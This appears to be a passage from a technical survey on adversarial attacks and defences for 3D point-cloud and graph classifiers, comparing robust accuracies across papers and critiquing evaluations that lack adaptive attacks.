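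DeepSym also had the best robust accuracy on two other datasets, though training used only one attack step. On ModelNet10, a smaller collection of ten classes, it reached 45.2%, compared with 27.3% for max pooling. On ScanObjectNN, a set of scans of real indoor objects, it reached 22.8%, compared with 16.8% for max pooling. The scans contain gaps and hidden surfaces, and Sun and colleagues found that people couldn't identify some of them even without an attack.

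### Learning from puzzles before adversarial training

A year later, a group with three of the same authors tested a different kind of improvement. In 2021, Sun, Cao and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions*, first trained networks on tasks that need no human labels, then trained them adversarially to classify objects. They used three tasks:

- Rotation. The network receives a rotated object and predicts which of 6 or 18 rotations it has undergone.
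- Jigsaw. A program cuts the space around the object into 27 or 64 small cubes and shuffles them. The network predicts which cube each point came from.
- Reconstruction. The network compresses the object into a short vector, from which a second network rebuilds it.

They applied this to PointNet, DGCNN and PCT, which is a transformer. DGCNN is a kind of GNN, because it links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and computes features from the differences between the point and those neighbours.

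The attacks had the same budget (0.05) and numbers of steps as in 2020. The table gives clean and robust accuracy on ModelNet40. The last column is for a combination of three networks, one for each task, with PGD attacking the combination as a whole.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Best task first | Three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 88.7% / 0.3% | 87.7% / 37.9% | 88.2% / 52.1% | 88.5% / 53.5% |
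| DGCNN | 91.5% / 3.2% | 90.6% / 62.0% | 90.0% / 67.4% | 91.4% / 69.4% |
| PCT | 92.1% / 2.3% | 89.7% / 49.1% | 89.8% / 51.3% | 90.4% / 57.9% |

Jigsaw was the best task for all three networks. Sun and colleagues chose the results in the "best task" column from 14 variants by robust accuracy on the test objects, which favours the method a little. But when they repeated the chosen variants with five random seeds, the averages were nearly the same, at 51.8%, 66.9% and 51.0%.

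The gain depends on doing the tasks in sequence. When the networks learned a task and adversarial classification at the same time, PointNet still improved, but DGCNN hardly did, and PCT fell as low as 40.9% with the jigsaw task. Joint training had worked on images. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because rotating or shuffling an image leaves its colour values unchanged, whereas doing the same to a point cloud changes the coordinates, which are the network's only input. In their view, the two kinds of training data then differ so much that they interfere with each other.

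### Local features

With plain adversarial training, DGCNN beats PointNet by 24 percentage points, which is more than any gain from self-supervised tasks. The two networks are almost equally fragile without adversarial training, so DGCNN's design helps only because the network gains more from that training, as GPRGNN and Graphormer did on graphs.

Sun and colleagues attribute this to local features. A small patch of a point cloud shows how smooth the object's surface is, so a network that processes each point together with its neighbours can correct for a moved point before the error reaches the rest of the network. PointNet lacks this stage, and although PCT has it, PCT's attention then lets a moved point influence every other point. The jigsaw task also fits the explanation, because it forces a network to recognise small pieces of an object. This explanation remains an interpretation, since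 DGCNN and PointNet differ in other ways too.

DGCNN was the most robust of the three networks, which Sun and colleagues had not expected in 2020. They left it out of their experiments that year because its search for nearest neighbours has no gradient, which they thought would make adversarial training ineffective.

They also tested part segmentation, in which the network labels each point, for example as the leg or the back of a chair. The score measures how much the predicted parts overlap with the true ones. PGD cut DGCNN's score from 84.2 to 42.0 with ordinary training, but only from 82.9 to 69.5 with adversarial training. The objects in this dataset all face the same way, so a network can learn that the lowest points of a chair are usually its legs. Moving points by 0.05 does little to disturb that pattern.

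### Whether point clouds are easier to defend

The 2021 figures lend some support to Liu and colleagues' earlier conclusion. With fewer than 10,000 training objects and no generated data, DGCNN reached 62.0% robust accuracy and lost only 0.9 points of clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues' network, trained only on real images, reached 56.85% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 40-step attack.

But the comparison depends heavily on the budget and the data. With the best self-supervised task, DGCNN's accuracy under attack fell from 76.7% at a budget of 0.04 to 54.1% at 0.06. Sun and colleagues describe 0.05 as the limit at which people can still classify objects correctly, so some attacked objects may no longer fit their labels. On the real scans of ScanObjectNN, adversarial training gave DGCNN only 30.9%, and the best task raised this to 41.3%. Noisy scans may be harder to defend than clean, computer-designed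 shapes.

### Whether the pooling finding holds

In the 2021 experiments, PointNet reached 37.9% with its ordinary max pooling and seven-step training. In 2020 it had reached 16.1%, and DeepSym 33.6%. The 2021 version used a different learning-rate schedule and a larger step size in the training attack. It also shifted the training objects slightly, following DGCNN, whereas the 2020 version rotated them, which probably explains part of the gap.

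Removing PointNet's T-Nets, two small subnetworks that realign the whole object and its features, raised robust accuracy from 34.1% to 37.9% in the 2021 study. An attacker who disturbs the alignment affects every point. But the 2020 experiments also left out the T-Nets, so their removal can't explain the difference between the 2020 and 2021 results.

In the 2020 experiments, sorting consistently beat max pooling across three networks and three datasets, and the explanation through gradients is convincing. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the baseline was weak. The 2021 experiments don't include DeepSym, so they can't show how much it would add to a well-trained PointNet. It might add even less to DGCNN, whose local stages combine information from many points before the final pooling.

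### Results from 2022 to 2026

Later defences are hard to place on this scale. Two of them combine adversarial training with contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar features to different versions of the same object. *PointACL* (2022) reports 27.51% robust accuracy on ModelNet40, compared with 4.03% without adversarial training. *PointCAT* (2022) replaces the gradient attack in training with a second network that learns to generate damaging noise.

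Recent papers often report much higher numbers, mostly as averages over a mixture of attacks:

- *APC* (2026) gives average accuracies on ModelNet40 of 84.7% for PointNet, 84.9% for PointNet++ and 83.4% for DGCNN under eleven attacks.
- Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *3D-ANC*, fix the last layer of the network so that all classes lie at equal angles from one another. They report that this raises DGCNN's accuracy under attack from 27.2% to 80.9%.
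- *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (2025) reports an average of 55.16% under eight attacks for a model with learned prompts, compared with 21.10% without them.

None of these figures shows progress beyond the 67.4% of 2021, because the attacks differ and some are clearly easier. An undefended DGCNN keeps about 3% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.05, so a set of attacks that leaves it at 27.2% is milder. In the prompt experiments, the model without prompts had 63.82% accuracy under PGD but 0.00% under another attack that moves points. A PGD attack that leaves an undefended model this accurate probably has a very small budget or too few steps.

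Attacks have also improved. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* that most gradient attacks move every point by the same amount. Their WAAttack scales each point's movement by the size of its gradient. It also multiplies the step size by 1.6 when progress is slow and by 0.8 when a step fails to lower the attack's objective. A second version, SubAttack, divides the points into four random groups. At each step it tries all 15 combinations of groups and moves the one that best balances damage against visible distortion.

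Both attacks succeeded on 98.5 to 100% of ModelNet40 objects against undefended networks, including PCT and CurveNet, a newer design. On PointNet, WAAttack's changes had about a third of the total length of those made by the best earlier attack in the comparison. But both attacks used a budget of 0.16, and Chen and colleagues give no results for a network trained on PGD examples. Undefended networks already fail almost completely under ordinary PGD, so the new attacks mainly show that the changes can be harder to notice.

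*Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) includes adversarial training among its defences and also tests Point Transformer and Mamba3D, two more recent networks. But its budgets of 0.18 and 0.45 are several times larger than 0.05, so its results are weak evidence about the robust accuracies from 2021.

Huang and colleagues plotted the features that PointNet computes for unaltered objects and found that classes still overlapped substantially after adversarial training. From this they infer that an attacker can easily make the network misclassify an object. But they cite Liu and colleagues' 2019 paper for their adversarial training, so the model may have been trained only on one-step attacks, and the finding may not apply to networks trained on PGD.

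The best evidence on PGD-trained networks still comes from the 2021 study, which tested them with a momentum attack, a different loss function and A-PGD, AutoAttack's adaptive-step version of PGD. DGCNN remained the most robust of the three networks in every test, and self-supervised training kept its advantage. But A-PGD is only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and point clouds have no public leaderboard like RobustBench where others routinely try to break the best models.

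## Points added, removed or rotated

Adversarial training helps networks such as DGCNN resist small movements of points, but an attacker can also add points, delete them or rotate the whole object. Training against movements alone gives little protection against some of these changes. In a 2026 test, one network trained this way was 2.2% accurate after an attacker added 100 points. Training on a mixture of changes protects more broadly, and some networks are immune to rotation by design. The reported gains are large for two newer defences that don't train on attacked objects, but neither has been tested against an adaptive attack.

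### Why one budget does not cover these changes

Sun and colleagues limited the change in each coordinate to 0.05. Suppose someone turns one of their objects by 10 degrees. A point at distance 1 from the axis moves by

$$2\sin(5^\circ) \approx 0.17$$

which is over three times the budget. The label doesn't change, because a chair turned by 10 degrees is still a chair and all the distances between its points are the same as before. A budget of 0.05 covers rotations of only about 3 degrees.

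Raising the budget to 0.17 would not solve the problem, because it would also let an attacker move each of 1,024 points by 0.17 in a different direction, which could destroy thin parts such as chair legs. A norm ball lets all 3,072 coordinates vary separately, which allows far more changes than the three angles that determine a rotation.

Norms can't measure attacks that add or delete points. Researchers usually measure these attacks with the Hausdorff or Chamfer distance instead, according to Naderi and Bajić (2023) in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*.

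### Distances between sets of points

Both measures match each point to the nearest point in the other cloud and square the distance between them. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these squared distances. The Chamfer distance adds them up in both directions:

$$D_C(P,P') = \sum_{p' \in P'} \min_{p \in P} \|p-p'\|^2 + \sum_{p \in P} \min_{p' \in P'} \|p-p'\|^2$$

The table applies them to an object with three points on a line, at 0, 0.5 and 1.

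| Change | Hausdorff, altered to original | Hausdorff, original to altered | Chamfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the last point to 1.2 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| Add a point at 1.2 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Delete the last point | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Turn the object 10 degrees about its first point | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.076 |

The one-sided Hausdorff distance depends on which cloud it is measured from. Measured from the altered cloud to the original, it is zero after a deletion, because every remaining point is where it was. Naderi and Bajić describe this direction in words, but their formula uses the opposite one, which is zero after an addition instead. Taking the larger of the two distances detects both additions and deletions.

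Neither measure handles rotation well. Rotating the object gives almost the same Chamfer distance as moving its last point, although only moving the point alters the shape. A defender who wants to include rotations has to list them as a separate kind of attack.

### Training on several kinds of change

In *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023), Ji, Wang and colleagues tested eight networks on ModelNet40 against eleven attacks. One attack adds 100 points, one removes the 200 most influential points, and nine move points by up to 0.16.

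The paper compares three groups of defences. The first removes suspicious or random points before classification, and the second rebuilds the object's surface. The third changes the training data, through ordinary adversarial training, mixtures of points from two objects, or the paper's own method, hybrid training.

Hybrid training divides the objects of each class into three equal parts. It adds 200 points to the objects in one part, removes 300 points from those in another, and perturbs the rest using PGD with a budget of 0.20. The network then trains on these altered objects along with the clean ones. All three changes are larger than those in the tests.

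The table shows accuracy in percent. "Combined" means hybrid training with an outlier filter and a network that rebuilds the surface.

| Attack | PointNet, no defence | PointNet, hybrid | PointNet, combined | DGCNN, no defence | DGCNN, hybrid | DGCNN, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 88.6 | 87.4 | 89.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 |
| Add (100 new points) | 71.8 | 83.4 | 87.3 | 83.7 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
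| Drop (200 points removed) | 59.6 | 77.6 | 80.8 | 73.1 | 86.1 | 82.9 |
| PGD | 34.3 | 80.2 | 76.7 | 19.0 | 81.4 | 72.9 |
| SIA (moves along the surface) | 31.4 | 53.1 | 76.3 | 51.0 | 66.3 | 81.8 |
| L3A (avoids poor local solutions) | 45.4 | 50.3 | 75.0 | 57.3 | 61.1 | 78.0 |
| AOF (changes the coarse shape) | 54.5 | 73.3 | 81.6 | 62.8 | 80.2 | 84.1 |
| KNN (keeps neighbours close) | 45.1 | 64.7 | 85.5 | 70.1 | 80.6 | 86.4 |
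| GeoA3 (preserves curvature) | 61.3 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 77.4 | 82.7 | 84.8 |
| AdvPC (designed to transfer) | 76.9 | 84.1 | 86.2 | 76.9 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| IFGM (repeated gradient steps) | 74.6 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 87.8 |
| Perturb (an early optimisation attack) | 85.6 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 87.3 |

Hybrid training raised accuracy against every attack without lowering clean accuracy. For PointNet, the average gain was 25 percentage points against the three attacks used in training and 12 against the other eight. For DGCNN, the gains were 27 and 8 percentage points. The other eight attacks all move points, as PGD does, so these results don't show that hybrid training protects against a different kind of change. *APC*, a more recent defence, also trains on a mixture of attacks, because a version trained on one attack did much worse on others.

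In the ablation, hybrid training with the outlier filter did almost as well as the full combination, while the filter and surface reconstruction without hybrid training did worst. Ji and colleagues warn that hybrid training requires much more computation.

Some of the paper's figures are unreliable. A smaller table lists 76.26% for PointNet with hybrid training under SIA, but the leaderboard lists that figure for the full combination. For four of the eight networks, the hybrid results under KNN and AdvPC are identical to those of another defence, so the table above leaves these networks out. The headline average of 83.45% for the full combination includes clean accuracy, and without it the average is 83.1%.

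Ji and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the defence, which they consider more realistic than full access, so they generated every altered object against a separate PointNet and then tested all the networks on it. An undefended DGCNN kept an average accuracy of 67.9% under these attacks. In Sun and colleagues' tests, PGD aimed directly at an undefended DGCNN had left it with about 3%, using less than a third of the budget. The benchmark therefore compares protection against transferred attacks and can't show how the defences would do against an adaptive one.

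### The comparison with several norms on images

Researchers face a milder version of this problem with images, because training against one norm may leave a network vulnerable to changes measured with another. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2020), Pratyush Maini, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter trained on several norms at once. At each step of the attack, their method tries a step for every norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most:

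$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \max_{\delta \in S_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here each $S_i$ is the set of changes that one norm allows. Hybrid training instead chooses an attack for each object in advance. If adding points to an object gives a loss of 0.2, removing points 0.3 and moving them 1.5, the image method would train on the object with moved points, but hybrid training would have only a one-in-three chance of doing so.

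Point-cloud researchers could generate one adversarial example of each kind, by adding points, removing points or rotating the cloud, and train on the one with the highest loss. Switching between kinds at every step of an attack would be harder than it is with images, because an added point can't be turned into a rotation partway through.

An attacker with eleven methods needs only one to succeed, so average accuracy across the attacks overstates robustness against that attacker. PointNet with hybrid training averaged 74.1%, but its accuracy under L3A was 50.3%, so it can have classified at most 50.3% of objects correctly under all eleven attacks. For the full combination, the average was 82.4% and the limit was 75.0%.

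### Training on worst-case rotations

The benchmark doesn't include rotations. Wang, Yang and Tao (2022), in *ART-Point*, trained networks to resist them with the usual min-max objective, in which the attacker can choose any rotation about the object's centre. Their attack searches over three angles instead of thousands of coordinates. For the angle around the vertical axis, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi_z} = \sum_i (x_i v_i - y_i u_i)$$

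where $(u_i, v_i)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the horizontal coordinates $(x_i, y_i)$ of point $i$.

An object has two points, at (1, 0) and (0, 1) seen from above, with loss gradients of (2, 0.5) and (0.3, 1). The first point contributes 0.5 to the derivative of the loss with respect to anticlockwise rotation, and the second contributes −0.3. The total is 0.2, so turning the object slightly anticlockwise raises the loss.

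The attack starts from a random orientation and takes ten steps. At each step, it computes this gradient for all three axes and rotates the object by a fixed amount around the axis with the largest gradient. The projection keeps the angles between −180 and 180 degrees, which allows every orientation. Unlike attacks on pixels or edges, this attack needs no limit on the rotation to preserve the label.

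Wang and colleagues found that networks overfitted when trained directly on the attacked objects, because the attack produced too narrow a range of examples. But a rotation that fools the network on one bench often fools it on others. ART-Point therefore collects the worst rotations for each class in a pool and applies random ones from the pool during training.

The standard version fills the pool once by attacking three trained networks, then retrains the target network. This is faster than repeated attacks, but the training examples no longer adapt to the network's current weaknesses. The method approximates the min-max problem less closely than PGD training on images does.

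### Networks that rotation cannot affect

Another solution is to design the network so that rotating an object doesn't change the prediction. Some networks use only quantities that stay the same when the object turns, such as the distances and angles between its points. Others are equivariant, meaning their internal features turn with the object in a predictable way, so a last step can remove the orientation. Similarly, false edges in a graph don't change an MLP's prediction.

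The table compares these designs with training on ModelNet40. VN-PointNet and VN-DGCNN are equivariant versions of the ordinary networks, and SFCNN uses rotation-invariant quantities.

| Network | Training | Worst-case rotation | Random rotation | No rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | Random rotations | 55.6% | 74.4% | 76.7% |
| PointNet | ART-Point | 85.6% | 84.3% | 85.5% |
| VN-PointNet | Random rotations | 77.2% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
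| DGCNN | Random rotations | 65.6% | 85.7% | 87.6% |
| DGCNN | ART-Point | 91.5% | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| VN-DGCNN | Random rotations | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| SFCNN | Random rotations | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.1% |

ART-Point clearly beats training on random rotations. It beats the equivariant design by 7.1 points for PointNet under random rotation but by only 0.3 for DGCNN. Wang and colleagues argue that invariant and equivariant designs lose accuracy on aligned objects, where orientation can be a useful clue.

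ART-Point's results in the worst-case column are hard to believe. A worst-case rotation should do at least as much damage as a random one, yet both networks trained with ART-Point were more accurate under attack than under random rotation. In a second test, the attack fooled ART-trained DGCNN on 6.6% of objects. If that counts only objects the network had classified correctly before the attack, its accuracy under attack would be about 85%, not 91.5%.

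The comparison includes no design newer than 2021. The guarantee that comes with an invariant design is also worth more than a few tenths of a percentage point. An attacker has only three angles to search, so testing ART-Point on a dense grid of rotations would be feasible and more convincing. Wang and colleagues tested only rotations, so their results don't show whether ART-Point helps or harms resistance to moved points.

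### Spreading the classes apart

Hybrid training and ART-Point both require the defender to list the attacks in advance. In 2025, Huang and colleagues tried to avoid this with 3D-ANC, which changes the last layer instead of training on attacked objects. It draws on neural collapse, which appears late in the training of image classifiers, when the features of each class gather around their average and the class averages spread out at equal angles.

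3D-ANC imposes this arrangement from the start. With $K$ classes, the vectors $m_i$ that represent them have length 1 and satisfy

$$m_i^{\top} m_j = -\frac{1}{K-1} \quad \text{for } i \ne j$$

Every pair of the 40 classes in ModelNet40 is about 91.5 degrees apart. Training can rotate the whole arrangement but can't change these angles. After ten rounds of training, a second loss starts to pull each object's features towards the average of its class and push them away from the nearest other class. This is meant to separate look-alikes such as desks and tables.

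The table shows accuracy for DGCNN. Adversarial training used IFGM examples. The last three attacks are designed to preserve the object's shape.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | 3D-ANC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFGM | 0.0% | 22.7% | 84.3% |
| Add (256 points) | 27.4% | 30.3% | 69.9% |
| Drop (200 points) | 69.6% | 59.1% | 84.6% |
| AdvPC | 4.3% | 2.5% | 81.3% |
| KNN | 12.5% | 5.5% | 80.4% |
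| GeoA3 | 4.8% | 4.5% | 31.9% |
| SI | 2.5% | 3.7% | 28.4% |

Clean accuracy also rose, from 88.9% to 90.9%. But the protection was much weaker against GeoA3 and SI, where a method that mixes points from two objects kept 53.8% and 41.9% accuracy. A model adversarially trained on one attack did worse against several others than a model with no defence.

Huang and colleagues report no adaptive attack on 3D-ANC, and there are two reasons to want one. First, the defence filters out outliers at test time, and the paper doesn't describe an attack that accounts for this. Second, the new last layer may simply make the gradients less useful to an attacker. On its own, the layer raised PointNet's accuracy under IFGM from 1.6% to 78.5% without any training on attacked objects. The filter may explain part of this gain, since it raised an ordinary PointNet's accuracy to 23.6%. An adaptive attacker could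 ignore the usual loss and push an object's features directly towards another class's vector.

### Using the shape of the surface

Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, also avoid training on attacked objects. They suspect that networks are fragile because of strong reactions to changes that barely affect an object's surface. Their method, manifold-aligned point recognition (MAPR), appends 17 numbers to each point's coordinates. One is an estimate of how sharply the surface curves there, and the others describe the point's surroundings at four scales.

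During training, MAPR turns each object slightly and adds small random movements. It then penalises changes in the prediction with

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{D(p,q)}{\|\Phi(X)-\Phi(X')\|^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are the two versions of the object, $p$ and $q$ the predictions for them, $D$ the difference between the predictions, $\Phi$ the added numbers and $\epsilon$ a small constant. If the predictions differ by 0.1 and the denominator is 0.02, the penalty is 5. If the surface has changed more and the denominator is 0.5, the penalty is only 0.2.

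This table gives accuracy on ModelNet40 with ordinary training, adversarial training and MAPR, in that order. CurveNet and PointMLP are newer networks. The average covers eight attacks.

| Network | Average | PGD, limit per coordinate | 100 added points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 37.9% / 44.2% / 53.1% | 11.4% / 21.6% / 32.8% | 11.6% / 16.3% / 36.6% |
| PointNet++ | 42.6% / 49.1% / 69.9% | 11.6% / 19.5% / 61.8% | 16.5% / 22.6% / 56.1% |
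| DGCNN | 45.6% / 66.0% / 65.7% | 7.5% / 42.6% / 50.2% | 25.7% / 45.3% / 43.6% |
| CurveNet | 66.2% / 71.5% / 74.1% | 63.9% / 75.6% / 69.5% | 0.4% / 2.2% / 42.3% |
| PointMLP | 42.9% / 56.6% / 72.6% | 10.8% / 32.8% / 55.8% | 6.3% / 10.2% / 84.4% |

Adversarial training against moved points need not protect against added ones, and CurveNet is the clearest example. Its adversarially trained version kept 75.6% accuracy under PGD but only 2.2% when the attacker added points. The 2023 benchmark was mild by comparison, since an undefended CurveNet kept 79.9% there after an attack that also added 100 points. The two attacks differ in other ways, but the main difference is probably that Alonso and colleagues aimed theirs at the network itself.

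MAPR took about half as long to train as the adversarially trained models, but the comparison is biased towards MAPR. The adversarial training limited the norm of the change, meaning its total length, to 0.05. If this limit applies to the whole cloud, as is usual for this norm, a typical point among the 2,048 moves only about 0.001. Training on such small changes does little to prepare a network for the other attacks.

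Alonso and colleagues don't describe an attack designed for MAPR, and one result suggests that ordinary gradient attacks work less well on it. With ordinary training, PGD damaged DGCNN and PointMLP far more than did an attack that averages gradients from several substitute networks. With MAPR, the substitute attack damaged both networks more than PGD did. This often means that a defended network's own gradients mislead the attacker, but the paper doesn't give either attack's budget.

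They also report no rotation attack. Twelve of the 17 added numbers are averages of coordinates, which change when the object rotates, so the design does not guarantee resistance to large rotations.

### Scanned objects and LiDAR

Alonso and colleagues repeated their tests on the hardest version of ScanObjectNN, a collection of scanned real objects. The columns are in the same order as before.

| Network | Average | PGD, limit per coordinate | 100 added points |
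|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 17.7% / 20.7% / 22.8% | 1.5% / 3.2% / 6.0% | 0.8% / 1.5% / 1.6% |
| PointNet++ | 23.3% / 28.0% / 37.5% | 0.0% / 0.6% / 16.1% | 13.2% / 24.6% / 33.5% |
| DGCNN | 26.2% / 34.5% / 32.3% | 0.5% / 6.2% / 7.2% | 32.1% / 27.4% / 7.5% |
| CurveNet | 35.9% / 41.8% / 42.6% | 14.6% / 27.7% / 26.3% | 5.7% / 2.7% / 2.9% |
| PointMLP | 26.6% / 33.0% / 38.6% | 0.4% / 4.4% / 6.2% | 24.1% / 11.2% / 61.4% |

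MAPR's average gain over ordinary training fell from 20.0 points on computer-made shapes to 8.8 on scans. Adversarial training made three of the five networks more vulnerable to added points, and MAPR cut DGCNN's accuracy under that attack from 32.1% to 7.5%. With ordinary training, average accuracy under attack fell from 47.0% on computer-made shapes to 25.9% on scans. Part of that fall reflects harder data, since clean accuracy also fell, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Sun and colleagues' DGCNN, which trained on PGD with a limit per coordinate, kept 30.9% accuracy, so the low PGD figures don't show that adversarial training fails on scans in general.

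The experiments on hybrid training, ART-Point and 3D-ANC all used computer-made shapes. Neither these papers nor the one on MAPR tested LiDAR data, the laser scans that self-driving cars use to detect objects, though Ji and colleagues cite a 2020 study of LiDAR detectors by James Tu and colleagues as an example of adversarial training. A detector has to find objects in a whole scene, so accuracy on single, centred shapes is a poor guide to how these defences would work on a road.

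## Filters and purifiers that clean the input

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and clean its inputs, either by deleting parts that look suspicious or by moving them back to where they probably belong. Such defences are easy to add to an existing model, and many did very well in early tests. DUP-Net, a filter for point clouds, kept 84.5% accuracy under an attack that cut PointNet's accuracy to 0.0%. But that attack was designed without accounting for the filter, and when Sun and colleagues designed one in 2020 that did, DUP-Net's accuracy fell to 0.0% too.

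Popular graph defences also did badly in an audit with adaptive attacks, yet a much larger benchmark from 2026 ranks one of them first. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies tested attackers with different knowledge. For point clouds, newer methods have higher reported accuracy than DUP-Net, but the paper on the most recent one, APC, describes no attack adapted to APC.

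### What image researchers learned

Mujkanovic and colleagues describe the history of image defences as a "bitter lesson". Until 2017, researchers tested most defences only against fairly weak attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Then Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting attacked images. The next year, with Anish Athalye, they examined nine defences and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients and could be broken.

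A defence obfuscates gradients when it makes them vanish, fluctuate or point in unhelpful directions. Inputs that fool the model still exist, but an attack such as PGD can no longer find them. An attacker can often get around this by using the real defence for the prediction and a smooth substitute for the gradient. RobustBench's second evaluation of MeanSparse applied the same idea by using a substitute gradient.

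Filters obfuscate gradients almost by design. A deleted point or edge does not affect the prediction, so its gradient is zero. The filter also either keeps or deletes each point or edge, so a small change to the input usually does not affect which ones it deletes.

### DUP-Net

DUP-Net has two stages, which process an object before PointNet classifies it:

1. Delete outliers. The filter computes each point's average distance to its two nearest neighbours. It deletes the point if this distance is more than 1.1 standard deviations above the average for the whole object.
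2. Upsample. PU-Net, a separate network, generates a denser cloud of 2,048 points from those that remain. This is meant to fill in missing detail and return the object to a natural shape.

Suppose nine points each have an average neighbour distance of 0.05, and the attacker has moved a tenth so that its average is 0.25. The mean is 0.07 and the standard deviation is 0.06, so the threshold is 0.07 + 1.1 × 0.06 = 0.136. The filter deletes the tenth point. But the threshold depends on the object's own distances, so it rises if the attacker moves more points. If five of the ten points had a distance of 0.25, the threshold would be 0.26 and the filter would delete nothing.

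Sun and colleagues tested DUP-Net with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest total movement that makes a classifier choose a particular wrong class. They attacked PointNet alone, then PointNet with the upsampler, then the whole defence. The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40 and the average length of the change to the whole cloud.

| Target of the attack | PointNet | With upsampler | Full DUP-Net | Length of change |
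|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.3% | 87.5% | 86.3% | 0 |
| PointNet | 0.0% | 23.9% | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| PointNet and upsampler | 2.3% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| Full DUP-Net | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.62 |

The original test of DUP-Net corresponds to the second row. The upsampler is a neural network, so an attacker can compute gradients through it. The outlier filter has no gradients, but at each step of the attack it keeps a specific set of points. The adaptive attack treats that set as fixed, computes gradients for the points in it, moves them and then runs the filter again.

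DUP-Net did force the adaptive attack to use about twice as much total movement. If that movement were equal for all 1,024 points, each would move by about 0.05, the same as Sun and colleagues' usual limit per coordinate. They judged from pictures that people would hardly notice the difference between these objects and those from the weaker attacks, but didn't test this with participants.

PGD was just as effective. With a limit of 0.01 per coordinate, it reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4%, slightly below the 7.1% for PointNet without the defence. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the upsampler, which is sensitive to small movements of many points. They call the attack naive in one place and adaptive in another, so it is unclear whether PGD needed to account for the filter.

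### A detector inside the network

GvG-PointNet++ is a version of PointNet++ designed to detect attacked regions within the classifier itself. It also uses each small group of points to predict the centre of the whole object. If the prediction is more than 0.08 from the true centre, the network treats the group as tampered with and ignores its features.

The original evaluation used PGD with the ordinary classification loss. Ignored groups pass on no gradient, so the attack had little information about how to change them. Sun and colleagues tried two other losses. With the first, the attack raises the classification loss while keeping the predicted centres accurate, so that the altered groups pass the check. With the second, it spoils as many centre predictions as possible, so that the network discards too much of the object to recognise it.

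When the attack could change each coordinate by at most 0.05, accuracy was 5.4% under the original loss, 2.2% under the loss that evades the check and 0.0% under the loss that triggers it. The difference was larger when the limit applied to the total length of the change instead. At the smallest such limit, 0.08, accuracy was 25.2% under the original loss and 7.5% and 8.5% under the two adaptive losses.

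Sun and colleagues' headline claim of 100% attack success is too strong for GvG-PointNet++, which kept between 2.1% and 8.5% accuracy under the adaptive attacks with a total-length limit. However, its accuracy was already low under the original attack at larger budgets. Sun and colleagues compare GvG-PointNet++ with MagNet, an image defence that also uses neural networks to detect attacks. They compare DUP-Net with ME-Net, an image defence that transforms the input and later proved vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

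### Three ways to filter edges

Graph filters rely on some property that distinguishes false edges from genuine ones. Jaccard-GCN uses the observation that early attacks tended to connect dissimilar nodes. For each edge, it computes

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of words in both papers}}{\text{number of words in at least one}}$$

and deletes the edge if the result is at or below a threshold. Suppose two papers each have 20 words from the vocabulary. If they share one word, the similarity is 1/39, or about 0.026, and if they share two, it is 2/38, or about 0.053. With a threshold of 0.03, the filter would delete a citation between the first pair and keep one between the second. An attacker who knows this only has to choose papers with two words in common.

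SVD-GCN uses the edges instead of the words. It writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of connection patterns and keeps only the strongest ones. Nettack's false edges mostly affect the weak patterns, so discarding those removes much of the attack's influence. In the resulting graph, any pair of nodes can have a fractional edge weight.

GNNGuard filters edges inside the network, before each layer. It compares two connected nodes by the cosine similarity of their current representations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. It deletes edges with a similarity below 0.1 and weights the others in proportion to their similarity. If a node has neighbours with similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.05, GNNGuard deletes the third edge and gives the other two weights of about 0.67 and 0.33. It then adds a weight for the node itself, rescales all the weights and blends them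 with those from the previous layer.

None of the three methods is designed to restore edges that an attacker has deleted. All three also rely on connected nodes resembling one another or forming strong patterns, as papers in citation networks usually do.

### The audit of graph defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published graph defences and found that almost none of the papers used adaptive attacks. Many described their attack only as PGD, which in most cases probably meant attacking an ordinary GCN and transferring the altered graph to the defended model.

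They chose seven defences to represent the main approaches, mostly the ones with the most citations, and fixed the choice before running any experiments. Besides Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, GNNGuard and Soft Median, the audit covered three others:

- ProGNN learns a corrected graph and the GNN's weights at the same time.
- GRAND trains on many copies of the graph with random features missing, and penalises differences between the predictions.
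- RGCN represents each node by a range of values instead of exact ones, and gives less weight to features that vary a lot.

Many of the defences were not very robust with their original settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned them to resist adaptive attacks without losing clean accuracy, which made the test conditions more favourable to them. They also tuned the undefended GCN. They ran every experiment on five random splits of Cora-ML and Citeseer, using evasion and poisoning attacks on both the whole test set and single nodes.

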